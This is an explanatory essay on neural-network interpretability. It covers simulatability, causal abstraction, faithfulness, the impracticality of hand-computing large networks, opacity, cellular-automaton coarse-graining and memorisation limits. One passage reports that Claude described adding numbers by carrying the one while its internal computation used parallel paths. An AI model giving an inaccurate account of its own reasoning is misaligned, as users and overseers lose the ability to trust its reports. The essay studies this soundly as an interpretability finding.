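# Simulating a faithful high-level abstraction of a neural network instead of every computation

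## What does it mean for a person to simulate a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic training procedure has adjusted using examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and record every calculation it performs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers therefore already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that knowing these facts does not let people understand the principles behind its behaviour. Interpretability is the field that tries to provide that understanding.

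Researchers disagree about what counts as understanding a model. One demanding standard is that a person understands a model if they can take an input, work through the model's calculations and arrive at its output in reasonable time. A model that meets this standard is called simulatable. Large networks don't meet it, but more recent work suggests a substitute. Researchers write a much smaller description of what the network computes, test experimentally whether the network really computes its output that way, and then have a person work through the description.

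### A forward pass by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network small enough to run with pencil and paper. It computes the logical operation AND, so its output should be "true" only when both of its inputs are true. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ take the value 1 for true and 0 for false. With its numbers rounded to two decimals, the whole network is three lines of arithmetic:

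$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$$
$$h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$
$$o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

A positive $o$ means true and anything else means false. For the input (0, 1), the first line gives −0.34, the second gives 0.94, and the third gives −0.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −1.20, which is false, as it should be. The four possible inputs come out like this:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $o$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
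| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network has seven parameters, the numbers that training normally sets and that stay the same for every input: four weights in the first two lines, an unwritten weight of 1 on each of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the −1.8. The values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, which change with the input. Units at the same stage of the calculation, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$, form a layer. Running the network once from input to output is a forward pass, and this one takes ten multiplications and additions and one comparison.

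Practical networks also use nonlinear functions. The standard unit, as described in Stanford University's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without nonlinear functions, extra layers add nothing. The AND network has none, so its two layers reduce to the single sum $1.28x_1 + 0.60x_2 - 1.8$.

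A language model runs the same kind of arithmetic on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The forward pass then computes a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports billions of computations for every word.

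### Lipton's strict standard

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton's test is whether a person given the input and the parameters could, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Later surveys repeat this demanding definition.

Lipton set two other kinds of transparency beside simulatability. Decomposability requires that every input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and a linear model has it because one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. (The last term is unstable. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, use it for understanding how a finished model gets from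 input to output.)

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the three as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. The AND network is hard to reconcile with that view, because anyone can step through it in a minute, but $0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ has no plain meaning that a person could attach to $h_1$. At least in this case, it seems a person can complete a calculation without knowing what its parts stand for.

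Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" time for a person to simulate a model is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition narrow the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. Simulating a billion-parameter network would take far longer than anything in that range. The same limits apply to models usually considered more interpretable. Lipton notes that a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

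Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single inference, meaning one run from input to prediction. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. If every path through a full tree has twenty questions, the tree has more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to contemplate at once, but a person needs only twenty answers to reach any one prediction. The length of an inference can also vary with the input. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted 17 operations for one input to a decision tree and 32 for another input to the same tree. An ordinary neural network has no such short paths, because every forward pass uses every parameter, so the calculation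 grows with the model.

### Stepping through and predicting

Much of the literature uses "simulatability" to mean that a person can predict a model's output, which is different from Lipton's test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed an experiment called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The person doesn't have to do the model's arithmetic and can reach an answer by any method, including guessing. To distinguish the two, this section uses "step-through simulation" for carrying out every calculation and "forward simulation" for predicting the output.

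Forward simulation is possible without stepping through: someone who knows that the small network above computes AND can predict all four of its outputs without using its parameters. People can also step through a network without being able to forward simulate it. Slack and colleagues gave about a thousand online participants worksheets for running small models by hand, with at most five inputs, and then asked what the model would output if one input changed slightly. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Each model had two possible outputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried, 77% got the right output from a decision tree, and 77% were right about the changed input. For neural networks, 60% got the right output by stepping through, and 54% were right about the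 changed input, which could not be distinguished from guessing. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network.

These figures probably understate what a patient, trained person could do, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the task. Still, they measure step-through simulation directly, and participants had difficulty even with networks that fit on a few worksheet pages.

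Forward simulation has had more attention. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their experiments, students saw 16 examples with a network's outputs, predicted its outputs on other inputs, saw the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then took a second test. Some tests used new inputs, and others used edited versions of inputs the students had seen. The network was wrong on half the test items, so knowing the right answer would not help. Before seeing any explanation, students predicted 63% of outputs correctly for movie reviews and 71% for income records. Of the five explanation methods, only LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, clearly raised accuracy on the income records, by 11 percentage points. No method clearly raised accuracy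 on the reviews.

So people can often predict a network's behavior correctly without seeing inside it. Current work commonly uses "simulate" in this predictive sense. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has participants predict 20 decisions of an AI system and uses the share they get right as a proxy for understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the predictor may be another language model instead of a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states that such tests measure how useful an explanation is to the predictor, not whether it matches the model's internal workings.

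### Causal models and faithful explanations

Checking an explanation against a network's internal workings takes an experiment, which can be described in terms taken from the study of causation. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the variables that directly cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. Meat on the grill cooks according to the flame, from 0 for raw to 3 for well done. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

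An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving all the other rules in place. Suppose someone fixes the flame at 1, regardless of the gas and the igniter. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3. Turning the knob down to 1 would also give rare meat, but it would change the gas level too, so it wouldn't isolate the flame's effect as the intervention does.

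A neural network is a causal model too, with activations as its variables and arithmetic as its rules, and researchers can intervene on any part of it. In the AND network with input (0, 1), forcing $h_1$ to 1.34 makes the output 1.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.48, which changes the answer from false to true. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step and hadn't just memorised the answer.

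Interventions of this kind bear on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge the whole field to make in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it. They argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation.

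In Anthropic's study, researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of carrying the one. But they found two parallel paths inside the network, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. This account is incomplete, because their tools capture only part of the computation. A person who simulated the network by carrying the one would also get 95. They would pass a forward-simulation test on this sum, and on every other sum the model gets right, while holding a false belief about how the network adds.

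### The relaxed standard

The proposal applies Lipton's test to a faithful high-level abstraction of the network instead of to every computation. Its three steps can be illustrated with a network that adds three numbers, an example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021).

1. Researchers write a high-level model, a small causal model with few variables and simple rules. For the adding network it might be: add $x$ and $y$ to get a subtotal, then add $z$.
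2. They look for the place in the network that holds the subtotal and test the guess by intervention. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at that place with the ones that arise for 4, 5 and 6. If the high-level model is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They repeat this over many pairs of inputs.
3. A person simulates the high-level model, stepping through each of its rules to reach an output.

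The second step guards against what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call "just-so" stories, accounts of a network that have nothing to do with its internal workings. The claim that Claude adds by carrying the one would be such a story, and it could pass any number of checks on Claude's final answers. The proposal can be of interest even if the match in this step is imperfect. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a network, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts one measure of degree, the share of the second step's interventions on which the network and the high-level model agree, and holds that an approximate match can still give a genuine explanation.

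Geiger, Lu and colleagues supply the first two steps as a method for explaining networks. The third relies on a stronger idea, that the high-level model is what *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls "an interpretable proxy for the network itself". A person who works through the proxy has met Lipton's test for the proxy, but has forward-simulated the network. They have predicted the network's output without following its calculations, by a route that experiments suggest resembles the network's own.

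## Is stepping through a billion-parameter network impossible in principle?

Replacing a network with a high-level model is worthwhile only if people really can't pass Lipton's original test. If they fail just because the work is tedious, enough patience, money or helpers might let them pass. A rough calculation shows how large the obstacle is.

### How long one token would take

In a dense network, where every forward pass uses every parameter, each weight costs about two operations: one to multiply it by an activation and one to add the product to a running total. (The AND network's seven parameters took ten operations instead of fourteen, because adding two numbers takes only one addition. In sums with thousands of terms the difference disappears.) A network with a billion parameters therefore needs about two billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person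 who did one operation every second, without eating or sleeping, would need

$$\frac{2\times10^{9}}{3.16\times10^{7}}\approx 63\text{ years}.$$

One operation per second is too fast for hand calculation. Most people need closer to a minute to multiply −0.39 by 206.54 on paper, and at one operation per minute, processing the same token would take 3,800 years.

A billion parameters is also small by current standards. Many of the largest networks are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's blocks. Mistral lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its open-weight model Large 4, but only 49 billion of them are active for a given token. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, and the technology outlet 腾讯科技 reports in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* that about 104 billion are active per token.

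| Network | Parameters used per token | Operations per token | Time at one operation per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one billion parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion | 63 years |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 98 billion | 3,100 years |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 208 billion | 6,600 years |

These figures cover a single token and leave out the comparisons between tokens that language models also make, which grow in number with the length of the text. The network has to process every token of the question and the answer, so a 100-token exchange with Large 4 would take one person about 310,000 years.

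Lipton let "reasonable" time vary by a few orders of magnitude. At one operation per second, a person could step through a network of about 1,800 parameters in an hour and one of 3.6 million in a working year of 2,000 hours. The billion-parameter network would take 278 working years.

### Dividing the work

Many people working at once could be much faster. A network with 60 layers of 4,096 units, where every unit receives all 4,096 activations from the layer before, has about a billion parameters. The units in a layer don't depend on each other, so 4,096 people could compute one unit each. Each person would do about 8,200 operations per layer, which takes a little over two hours at one per second, and the group would finish a token in just under six days of continuous work.

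With 16.8 million people, one for each weight in a layer, the work goes faster still. Each person does one multiplication, then they add the products in pairs, add those sums in pairs, and so on. Twelve rounds of addition reduce 4,096 products to one total. If passing the numbers around takes no time, each layer takes 13 seconds and each token takes 13 minutes.

After that, adding people doesn't help, because nobody can start a layer until the previous one is finished, or start the second token of an answer until the first is known. A 100-token answer would still take about 22 hours. That is arguably a reasonable time, so the arithmetic alone doesn't make a forward pass impossible for a large enough group of people who follow instructions.

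The crowd can't pass Lipton's test, which requires that *a person* be able to step through the model. Each member of the crowd sees one product and a few sums. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony produced enormous logarithm tables in much this way, by giving most of the arithmetic to workers who only had to add and subtract and didn't need to know what a logarithm was.

### What happened when people traced small models

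Slack and colleagues tested how people cope with calculations millions of times shorter. Each participant worked through, in random order, a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. They trained the models on invented data with two, three or five inputs, so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. They had also planned to include ten inputs, but dropped the idea after seeing how long participants in a pilot study took.

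One of their worksheets, for a network with two inputs, has about forty small steps, including 18 multiplications, followed by a final formula. For logistic regression, the worksheet includes a suggestion to type that formula into Google.

With the logistic regression, 64% of participants got the right output, compared with 60% for the network, and 62% got it right for the changed input. Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable only if people succeed at both tasks. 64% of participants succeeded at both with the tree, 46% with the logistic regression and 36% with the network. Guessing would succeed at both 25% of the time.

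Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that more operations would take participants more time and lower their accuracy. Time did rise with the number of operations. Accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend within the other two types of model, possibly because their operation counts covered a narrower range. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations. They counted operations by instrumenting the program that ran each model, so the number includes steps such as looking up a value in memory. They tested no tree or logistic regression of that length, so they couldn't tell whether the length or the type of model caused the failures.

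Input-output results like these don't support an estimate of the human error rate. Participants did barely better on a five-input logistic regression, which takes only about ten steps before the final formula, than on networks with at least four times as many steps. If slips had accumulated steadily from step to step, accuracy on the networks would have dropped to almost exactly 50%. More likely, many participants never understood the worksheets, and those who did could manage both kinds of model.

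Suppose a trained person makes one mistake in every thousand operations. They would finish a hundred-step calculation without a mistake about 90% of the time. Over two billion operations, they would make about two million mistakes. To have an even chance of finishing all two billion without one, they could make only one mistake in every 2.9 billion operations.

Not every slip would matter. The person only needs to find which token gets the highest score, and a wrong digit in the third decimal place of one activation will rarely change that, though a lost minus sign might. The crowd can also catch slips by duplicating the work. If four people do each operation independently and repeat it whenever they disagree, an error gets through only when all four make the same mistake. At one slip per thousand operations, that would happen at most about 0.002 times per pass. So human error means the job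 takes several times more labour, but it doesn't make the job impossible.

### What kind of impossibility?

Stepping through a billion-parameter network isn't impossible in principle, if that means logically impossible. A forward pass is a finite list of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and a person with enough time and paper could do all of them. The same is true of anything a computer can run.

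Philosophers of science have argued about whether it matters that a computation is possible in principle. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) discusses scientific simulations, such as climate models, and responds to another philosopher's claim that everything in a simulation could in principle be worked out without computers. Humphreys calls that kind of remark "a philosophical fantasy", because what matters to science is what people can do in practice. A weather forecast, for example, is useless if it takes a million years to calculate.

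Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) adapts the idea to language models and adds that the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps from input to output in time.

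If every multiplication is a relevant element, a billion-parameter network is essentially opaque to any individual human. The calculation would take one person 278 working years, which is longer than anyone lives. Humphreys's definition also requires someone to know all the elements at one time, so even a person who had finished the calculation and kept a written record would fall short, because they would have forgotten much of it.

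For smaller networks, the obstacle is time. A network with ten million parameters needs 20 million operations per token, which would take a person just under three working years. A determined person could do that. There is no sharp line between this case and the billion-parameter one, which fits San Pedro's view in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees.

Other kinds of models can have the same problem. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests which properties are enough to make a network opaque by adding each one to a model that people find easy to understand. One such model is Naive Bayes, which weighs each piece of evidence separately. When it classifies a short film review, a person can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long to hold in short-term memory.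 Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to prevent experts from explaining a model's outputs, but the use of continuous numbers is not.

The weak point in the case for essential opacity is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole simulated climate at one moment, there are few enough for a scientist to know. If they are as small as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. By the same reasoning, the count of two billion establishes that a network is essentially opaque only if we assume that every multiplication is relevant. The relaxed standard depends on the possibility that a handful of larger units are the relevant ones, in which case the network might not be essentially opaque.

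### Proofs that no one can check by hand

Mathematicians met a similar problem in 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. The proof isn't surveyable, in the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's terms, because mathematicians can't definitively check it by hand.

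In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey describe the dispute that followed. Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem is true, but argued that their knowledge rests partly on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Because that premise comes from experience, he held that people know the theorem the way they know an experimental result, not by reasoning alone.

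Tyler Burge disagreed, and compared the computer with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may rely on remembering that they proved a lemma that morning. They don't need to test their memory first, and their published proof contains no premise about their brain. In Burge's view, Appel and Haken could rely on the computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning faster than they could. If they later found that the machine was faulty, they would have to withdraw the claim, just as they would if they had misremembered a lemma.

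Duede and Davey agree with Burge, provided that the mathematicians understand what the program does. Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case the computer was checking and how. Duede and Davey imagine instead a neural network that has learned to sort graphs by whether four colours are enough, has never made a mistake, and approves all 1,834 cases. Its record would be a strong reason to believe the theorem, but Duede and Davey deny that its verdict would give people mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say how it judged each graph.

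They also describe a way around this problem. If an opaque system writes out its proof in a formal language, a simple program can check it line by line, confirming for instance that inference 15,435 correctly uses a standard rule. People can then know that the proof is correct, even if it is too long to read and they don't know how the system found it.

Both Burge and Tymoczko, then, allow that people can know the result of a calculation they haven't surveyed. The software that runs a network multiplies and adds just as a person with a pencil would, and anyone can say which weight it is on at any moment. By Burge's argument, someone who reads the output from a screen already knows that this network gives this output for this input. Stepping through the arithmetic by hand for sixty-three years would confirm that but add very little. It wouldn't provide the account that Duede and Davey find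 missing, of *how* the network is judging the graph.

### Finishing every step without understanding

Beisbart makes this argument with a thought experiment. Super-scientist Susan knows and has checked every calculation in a large computer simulation, but she may still not see how they are connected. For example, she knows that one variable was above 0.8 and two others were above 0.1 at one step, and that the first variable was above 1 at the next, but she might not realise that the earlier values explain the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. Philosophers generally take both abilities to be part of understanding, so Susan can know every step without understanding the calculation.

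Slack and colleagues' data from human participants offer some support. Of the 556 participants who gave the right output for the neural network, 337 (61%) were also right about what it would do with a slightly changed input. The equivalent figure was 72% for logistic regression and 83% for decision trees. The comparison is rough because some of those 556 had guessed. Even so, completing the network's calculation seems to have prepared people poorly for predicting how it would respond to a changed input.

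John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument of this type. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes back answers so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for a machine to understand, since the person can run the whole program without understanding Chinese.

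The most common reply is that the person is only one part of the system. The whole room, including the rulebook and the notes, might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand any Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the outcome hardly affects step-through simulation, where the question is whether the *person* understands the program. Even if the whole room understands Chinese, the person inside may have no idea why the rules produce good answers.

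A better reply is that someone who worked in the room for years might notice that a certain shape turns up whenever the questions are about food, and might gradually work out what the rules are doing. That is surely possible, and it is roughly how researchers study networks. But the understanding would come from finding patterns across many runs, and a person stepping through a billion-parameter network would spend a lifetime on one token and have nothing to compare it with. Even complete records may not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", with no obvious way to find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

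One clear use of stepping through a model is to check that a result was calculated correctly. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who may want to confirm that a program calculated a client's high risk score properly. The lawyer can do that without understanding why the formula has those weights. Checking by hand is a real protection when the formula is small, but a second computer is better at checking a large network.

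### Could a simulatable model outperform people?

Another objection is that the strict standard is misguided because it excludes every system that is better than people. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argues that a simulatable model must be at human level or below, since otherwise a person couldn't follow it. For example, Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations. If people could simulate this method, they could beat a strong program by following the same steps. Lipton similarly worries that some arguments against black-box algorithms seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks.

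In a good reply below the essay, one commenter points out that training might discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of but that people could easily follow once they had it. Such a model would be simulatable and would also do better than any person had before. The objection assumes that people can follow only procedures they could have invented, but ordinary mathematics has many counterexamples, such as schoolchildren doing long division. The commenter adds that deep learning doesn't work this way. The reply shows that a superhuman model *could* be simulatable, but it gives no reason to expect that a trained network will be.

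The essay's solution is to change the test so that a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, returns all the materials, and then has to run it with a pen and blank paper, taking as long as necessary. Monte Carlo tree search passes because its rules are short enough to learn, although a single move might take ages. A large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights.

Commenters pointed out that a large decision tree fails for the same reason, and that someone who had memorised the training data and the training procedure could in theory rebuild the network from scratch. The essay's author accepted the point about large trees, answered that rebuilding the network would show only that people understand the training process, and conceded that the definition was not meant to be precise. The definition still improves on the strict standard in one respect, because it allows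 unlimited time for the arithmetic but limits what the person can carry in their head. A person who can run an algorithm from memory must have learned its rules, whereas Susan need not have learned them to do all her checked calculations.

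## Can a computation too long to follow have a short faithful description?

The result of a long calculation can have a short description. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. A person who can't follow every step of a network's computation might still be able to work out its result with a similar shortcut, if the network has one.

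### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no short faithful description. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than it takes to run it. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position at any future time. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that people can effectively find the outcome of an irreducible process "only by explicitly tracing each step".

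Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight values as a binary number.

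Some of these rules produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured that most such rules are irreducible. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005), they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can emulate any computer. They also found the definition of irreducibility somewhat loose, since it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine.

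### Coarse-graining rule 146

Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to the value of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether someone who wanted to know less could get away with less work. They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replace each block with a single cell, using a summary function $P$ that throws information away. Then they look for a second rule, $f_B$, that predicts the summaries without using the original cells. If $f_A$ is the original rule, the condition for every starting row $a$ is

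$$P\big(f_A^{N}(a)\big) = f_B\big(P(a)\big).$$

Running the original rule for $N$ steps and then summarising the result must give the same row as summarising first and then running the new rule for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld accept only exact matches.

One of their examples is rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern. They reduce it to rule 128, one of the simplest.

| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
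|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each block has three cells and counts as 1 only if it is 111. This works because of how rule 146 can produce three 1s in a row. Those 1s depend on five cells in the previous row, which form three overlapping three-cell patterns, and each pattern must be 001, 100 or 111.

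- If the first pattern is 001, the second starts with 01, and no pattern that starts with 01 produces a 1.
- If the first is 100, the second starts with 00 and must be 001. The third then starts with 01, which fails again.
- If the first is 111, the second starts with 11 and must be 111, and so must the third.

Three 1s can therefore come only from five 1s. By the same reasoning, five come only from seven, and seven only from nine. After three steps, a block is 111 exactly when that block and both of its neighbours were 111 at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks. Changing the last of nine cells is enough to break the chain:

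| | Nine 1s | Last cell changed to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 111 111 111 | 111 111 110 |
| After one step | 1111111 | 1111110 |
| After two steps | 11111 | 11110 |
| After three steps | 111 | 110 |
| Middle block counts as | 1 | 0 |

Rule 146 takes nine cell updates per block (three cells for three steps) where rule 128 takes one. Rule 128 can also be predicted without running every step, because after $t$ steps a block is 1 exactly when it and the $t$ blocks on each side all started as 1. To find out whether a block will be all 1s after 3,000 steps of rule 146, which correspond to 1,000 steps of rule 128, you only have to check whether the 2,001 blocks centered on it are all 1s now.

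Rule 128 is a perfectly faithful description of rule 146, but it omits most of what makes rule 146 interesting. The summary treats 000 and 010 as the same, although swapping one for the other in the starting row can change the detailed pattern without limit. If the starting row is random, a block has a one in eight chance of being 111 at the start, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The summary is soon almost all zeros, while the underlying cells still look random.

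Rule 184 has a more useful summary. The rule is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in pairs and keep only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting rule has three values, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. It follows the jams exactly without recording which cell of a pair holds a car.

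Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, and suspect that a lack of computing power explains their failure with the other 16, which include rule 30. The evidence about *provably* irreducible rules is weaker. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so a summary that records only where 01010 occurs will be all zeros after the first row. This is predictable but trivial, as they acknowledge. They found a less trivial summary for a 14-state automaton that can emulate any other. If the unspecified entries in its rule table are filled in suitably, the automaton has a four-state summary whose cells never change and which captures three kinds of lasting structure.

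The earlier paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* also constructs an example by hand. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and the summary keeps only the digit. The example is contrived, but it shows that a process can be irreducible as a whole and still have a part that follows a simple rule.

### What carries over to neural networks

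Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition on blocks has the same form as the condition on a high-level model of a network. Running the system and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and then running the summary. Their examples also show that a short and exact account of some of what a system does can exist even when no one can follow every step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's reason for expecting short faithful descriptions to be common doesn't carry over to neural networks. They argue that coarse-graining works so often in cellular automata because a much simpler rule generates the table for updating blocks of cells. In rule 146, the table for blocks of three cells has 512 entries of three bits each, or 1,536 bits, but eight bits generate all of it. When they paired up cells to turn the 256 elementary rules into four-state rules, about a third had a two-state summary,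 compared with only about one in 16 million four-state rules picked at random.

A trained network isn't random either, but it has different weights in every layer, and nobody knows of a short rule that generates them. Rebuilding the network from its training data doesn't count as a short rule, because the data takes up far more space than the network. So we can't use the success rate for automata to estimate how often networks have simple high-level descriptions.

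Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle to describing networks briefly than it sounds. In the strict sense Israeli and Goldenfeld use, it concerns how a process behaves as it runs forever, but a forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers. The relevant question for a network is whether a much smaller calculation could give the same outputs. Information theory gives a fairly clear answer for anything the network has memorised.

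### How much can a network memorise?

Suppose a network has memorised $n$ random bits. There are $2^n$ possible sequences, but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ descriptions that are more than $k$ bits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in $2^k$ can have such a description. The chance that a description saves more than 100 bits is below one in $10^{30}$, however long the sequence is.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how large $n$ can get. They trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so the models could predict the data only by memorising it. They measured the amount memorised by how much the trained model's predictions would help to compress the data. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with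 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form "subject, relation, object". They mainly found that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the number of activations it uses for each token. This doesn't remove the limit, because the comparison leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every subject and object. With their largest dataset, the table contained 99% of the parameters.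 When they counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off.

| Study | What the network memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity at one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 | 450 megabytes |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 | 255–274 megabytes |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 98 megabytes |

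The last column assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters, but even a large error would make little difference to the argument. A printed page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds at most 16,000 bits, so 450 megabytes of arbitrary content would fill at least 225,000 pages. Even at the lowest estimate, the content would fill 49,000. No high-level model that a person could work through can reproduce that content.

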